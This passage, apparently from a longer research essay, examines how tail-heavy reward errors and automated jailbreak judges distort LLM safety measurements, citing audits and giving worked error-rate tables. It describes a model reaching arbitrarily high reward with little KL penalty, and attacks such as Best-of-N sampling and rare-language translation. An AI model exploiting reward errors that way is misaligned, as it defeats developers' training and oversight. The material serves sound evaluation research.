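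The worst tenth is also too broad to reveal very rare failures. If one answer in 100,000 changes from a toxicity score of 0 to 1, the worst-tenth average rises by only about 0.0001. A tester could average the worst 0.1% instead, but with 30,000 answers that average would use only 30 scores. *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* proposes fitting a Generalized Pareto distribution to stabilise such averages when data are scarce, but this again requires estimating ξ.

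### Heavy-tailed errors in training

Tail shape could still matter when developers train a model to maximize a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, which predicts human ratings. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

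Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail if errors in the reward have a heavy tail. A model could then get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty while being no more useful than before.

Suppose a trained model gives 1% of its probability to answers with rewards above 1,000, which raises its average reward by about 10 or more. If the original model's rewards had a tail of 1/t³, it would produce such answers once in a billion times, and the KL divergence would be only about 0.15. The trained model could get the same gain with a divergence of about 0.0003 by instead giving a probability of one in 100,000 to answers with rewards above a million. If the original tail were exponential, exp(−t), the first change would require a divergence of about 10.

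This theorem concerns reward errors, so the toxicity results for the four models don't contradict it. But the danger may not be present in current reward models. Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones and found mostly light tails, with one ambiguous result on random text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, likewise describe common open reward models as often light-tailed on familiar prompts. They had to create heavy tails by raising rewards to a high power, and training with a KL penalty then became unstable. A penalty based on Rényi divergence, which punishes large changes in probability more strongly, worked better.

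Light-tailed reward errors do not guarantee safety either. The theoretical result that they are safe assumes that the errors are independent of an answer's real quality, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge is probably false. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied systems that generate N answers and return the one with the highest reward. With independent errors, heavy tails eventually make the choice no better than random as N grows. If the errors are largest for bad answers, even normally distributed errors, which have light tails, can make the choice worse than random.

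These failures may appear only at a very large N. In one simulation, the errors followed a heavy-tailed distribution that resembles the normal distribution, and the chosen answers were still improving at N = 512, although in theory the gains must eventually disappear. Gui and colleagues therefore check directly whether the highest-scoring answers are correct more often than average. This check requires answers of known quality, but it uses only the order of the scores, so converting the scores to logits or raising them to a power doesn't change the result. On real sets of answers, they found few failures among the highest scores, all in code generation.

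## Errors by automated judges when one success counts

Picking the highest-scoring of many answers can also distort a safety test. Testers who have an automated judge label thousands of answers often count an attack on a request as successful if the judge flags any of them. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, define the attack success rate this way. With N requests and K answers to each, it equals

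(1/N) Σᵢ maxₜ J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ),

where J is 1 if the judge flags answer t to request i and 0 otherwise.

An attack on a request counts as successful if the judge marks any of the K answers as harmful, so the result is a maximum, with a breakdown point of only 1/K. If all 1,000 answers to a request are harmless, one wrong verdict is enough to record a success. In a test with 100 requests and 1,000 answers to each, 100 wrong verdicts could raise the attack success rate from zero to 100% if each fell on a different request. The same 100 errors would change the average share of answers judged harmful by only 0.1 percentage points. Missed harmful answers affect the success rate less, because the judge has to miss every harmful answer to a request to hide a success.

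If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success in 1,000 harmless answers. Nguyen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers reports a success for 39.5% of requests after 50 answers each.

Testers rarely check a judge thoroughly enough to rule out such small error rates. By the 3/n rule, showing that a judge wrongly flags at most 0.1% of harmless answers requires it to classify about 3,000 of them without a mistake. Angell and colleagues, who acknowledge that judges make errors, sampled 10,000 answers per request. At that scale, an error rate of one in 50,000 could account for all the failures they found in Olmo-3-7B. Nothing suggests that all of those failures were judge errors, but ruling out that error rate by the same method would require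 checking about 150,000 harmless answers by hand.

In practice, a judge's errors aren't independent. A model tends to refuse the same request in similar words, so a judge that misreads one refusal may misread many. This concentrates the false successes in fewer requests, so calculations that assume independence overstate how many requests are affected.

Nguyen and colleagues had Llama 2 7B answer 50 harmful requests 100 times each, with no jailbreak. A keyword check, which counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, gave an attack success rate of 100%. A fine-tuned classifier gave 80%, and a Qwen3 model following written criteria gave 50%. An informal manual review found a rate of about 42%. With one answer per request, all three judges gave 0%, so repeated sampling probably did uncover real failures. However, the choice of judge could double the apparent number of failures.

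Judges can also overstate failures in the input tail. In the same study, the keyword check put the success rate of attacks that translated requests into rare languages at 96.0%, while the Qwen3 judge put it at 2.7%. For one of the three models tested, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English.

### An audit of four judges

A March 2026 audit compared the verdicts of four judges with about 6,600 human labels. The labelled answers came from several types of attack on four models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The judges' accuracy was often only about 50%.

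The judges' accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. On requests made without a jailbreak, the accuracy of HarmBench's own judge ranged from 45% on answers from Llama 3.1 8B to 58% on answers from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped much. For another judge, JailJudge, the AUC on Llama's answers ranged from 0.64 for one attack to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, for a variant of that attack.

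The audit then multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, this adjustment moved Best-of-N, an attack that tries many variations of a request, from the highest success rate to the lowest.

A judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful, can differ between attacks even if its error rates don't. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 1% of harmless ones. If an attack makes 10% of answers harmful, about 91% of the flagged answers will be harmful. If it makes only 0.5% harmful, precision drops to 31%. Correcting for the judge's errors will therefore tend to reduce the measured success rate more for an attack that relies on many weak attempts.

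### How the choice of answers affects accuracy

The audit's human labels cover only answers that one judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This left out most of the obvious refusals, which judges usually get right. A judge's accuracy on the answers it flagged is its precision, which can be far lower than its accuracy on all answers.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) avoided this selection in *What Counts as Attack Success?* by having one of the researchers label all 1,040 answers that two Llama models gave under an attack. The researcher found 48 harmful. The next table shows five of the eight judges in the study. The percentages are calculated from the study's counts, and the last column assumes independent errors.

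| Judge | Harmful answers missed, out of 48 | Harmless answers flagged, out of 992 | Accuracy, all answers | Precision | Chance of a false success in 50 harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword check | 7 | 27 | 96.7% | 60% | 75% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 97.8% | 69% | 64% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 97.4% | 82% | 26% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 92.3% | 22% | 90% |
| GPT-4o with written criteria | 9 | 8 | 98.4% | 83% | 33% |

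The judges look excellent when measured on all answers because more than 95% were harmless and most of those were easy to classify. Their precision was much lower, and even the most accurate judge would report a false success for about a third of harmless requests after 50 answers to each.

So the audit shows that judges have trouble telling real successes from false ones among answers that one judge has already flagged, not that they perform at chance on ordinary output. Their difficulty with flagged answers is still a serious problem for the any-success rule, because the result depends on them.

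Chance performance on this set is also hard to determine, because it depends on the share of harmful answers. If 60% of the labelled answers were harmful, a judge that flagged everything would be 60% accurate. But the percentages for harmful and harmless answers appear to be swapped in the audit's paper, which gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442.

The audit reveals little about how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the answers it had passed. Misses can be common, since the HarmBench classifier missed 21 out of 48 harmful answers. A judge that catches half of all harmful answers has a 97% chance of flagging at least one of five independent ones, but only a 50% chance of flagging a single one. The any-success rule therefore makes up for misses when a model fails often, but not when it fails only once.

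### Comparing models and attacks

Suppose a judge catches a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. If a share α of a model's answers is harmful, the judge will on average flag

sα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Comparison requires valid measurement* to show how a judge can make equally safe models look different. In their example, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge measures a success rate of 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because most of its errors on the first are missed harmful answers, while most on the second are harmless answers flagged as harmful.

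Something similar happened in the test by Wan and colleagues. By the human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3, too small a difference to rank the models. Llama 3 looked safer under the HarmBench classifier, which put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, but Llama 2 looked safer under OpenAI Moderation, which put them at 3.5% and 7.7%. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's answers, and 32 of those were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Flagging refusals is especially damaging under the any-success rule, because a safe model refuses nearly every time and a single wrongly flagged refusal counts as a successful attack.

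Some of these disagreements concern the definition of harm. Wan and colleagues did not count fake news as harmful when it was obviously a joke, but some of the judges did. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

Comparisons are also misleading when attacks get different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack, with 392 answers per request, succeeded on 89% of requests, and another, with one answer per request, succeeded on 31%. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time. The researchers also sent each of a set of plain requests to Llama 2 7B at a high temperature, repeating each one 50 times, and recorded at least one success on 83% of them. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks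 against the same model, though with a different judge.

### Several flagged answers to one request

Many reported successes have more than one flagged answer, but multiplying by precision treats each success as if it had only one. If each flagged answer has a 54% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is harmful is 79% for two flagged answers, 90% for three and 98% for five.

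Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) use this argument to defend repeated sampling in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, an earlier paper that shares an author with the audit. They had two people check 400 answers that StrongREJECT had flagged. Harmful answers made up 59% of those from tests with one answer per request, and 54% of those from tests with many answers per request in which StrongREJECT had flagged only one.

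The researchers then corrected their attack success rates. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the rate with 50 answers per request fell from 65% to 62%, while the rate with a single answer fell from 32% to 25%. The correction often lowered rates less with repeated sampling because most successful runs had several flagged answers.

The single-answer figures don't match the reported precision, however. Multiplying 32% by 0.59 gives 19%, but the corrected rate of 25% implies a precision of about 79%. If 59% is correct, false positives inflated the single-answer rate even more than the paper's table shows. If 79% is correct, a flag was much more reliable in a single-answer test than when it was the only one among many answers.

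A bigger uncertainty is whether errors on the same request are independent. In the audit, judges' accuracy varied considerably between requests, which suggests that the errors aren't independent. Suppose flagged answers are always harmful for half of the requests and harmful only 8% of the time for the other half. The average precision is still 54%, but the chance that five flagged answers to the same request include a harmful one falls from 98% to 67%. Beyer and colleagues did not specifically check runs with several flagged answers, so we can't tell from their labels how often all the flags in such a run are wrong.

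Their results also suggest why false positives are common in these tests. StrongREJECT's scores fell roughly into three groups, with refusals below 0.1, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant answers between 0.3 and 0.5, and harmful answers above 0.5. The threshold for success is 0.5, so small scoring errors can turn some answers in the middle group into false positives. Most of the attacks they tested did little to make compliant answers more harmful. The most effective one worked mainly by reducing refusals, which can leave more answers in the middle group.

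### What the remedies cost

The audit recommends requiring several flagged answers before recording a success. Requiring r flagged answers raises the rule's breakdown point from 1/K to r/K. The table shows the chance of recording a success in 1,000 answers, assuming that errors are independent and that the judge catches every harmful answer and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

| Flagged answers required | No harmful answers | 1 in 1,000 harmful | 1 in 100 harmful |
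|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 8% | 32% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5% | 98.5% |

Requiring three flagged answers removes most of the false successes and still catches nearly all requests that often get harmful answers. But about two-thirds of the time, it would miss a request with a real failure rate of one in 1,000. A run with exactly one harmful answer and no false positives would never count as a success. The rule works worst for the far output tail, which is the reason for taking so many samples.

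Multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision doesn't throw out any requests, but it can't identify the real failures. If the judge flags just one answer across 100 requests, a precision of 54% gives a corrected success rate of 0.54%. If the judge missed nothing, the true rate is either 0% or 1%, and a developer who wants to fix failures needs to know whether the flagged answer is one.

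Precision also ignores misses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a standard correction from epidemiology that includes them. It estimates the true share of positive cases as

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where p is the share of answers that the judge flags, q₁ the share of harmful answers it catches and q₀ the share of harmless answers it passes. Suppose a judge flags 1.1% of answers, catches 80% of harmful ones and passes 99% of harmless ones. The corrected share is about 0.13%. If the judge really passes 98.9% of harmless answers, the corrected share is zero, so this correction needs an extremely accurate estimate of q₀ when failures are rare. It also estimates the share of harmful answers, not the share of requests with at least one.

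The denominator approaches zero as a judge's accuracy approaches chance, which magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using the same error rates for two models can bias the comparison between them. No such correction can recover failures when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents that handle transactions, in which an automated judge found no defects but people confirmed 23, and the corrected estimate was zero or below.

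Testers can also restrict a test to requests that are easier to judge. The audit's ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests out of 100 on which judges were most accurate. This raised their average accuracy from 57% to 70%, which is still low. The test also can't detect failures on the other 59 requests. Because accuracy differed between types of harm, the 41 requests may over-represent harms that are easy to recognise.

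Checking the flagged answers by hand best preserves a test's sensitivity to a single failure. In a test with 100 requests and 1,000 answers each, a false positive rate of 0.1% leaves only about 100 harmless answers to read. One real failure still counts if the judge flags it and the reviewer recognises it. A lower threshold for flagging would catch more real failures but require more reading.

Using several judges can help if reviewers read every answer that any judge flags. In the test by Wan and colleagues, at least one of the eight judges flagged 122 of the 1,040 answers, including at least 45 of the 48 harmful ones. Voting among judges is less reliable, because the audit found requests on which judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

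Hand-checking depends on the reviewer's knowledge. Wan and colleagues noticed that someone with programming experience can tell whether code would work, but may find an invented claim about an unfamiliar country plausible. Checking answers about chemical or biological weapons would require specialists, who may have time to read a hundred answers but not a hundred thousand.
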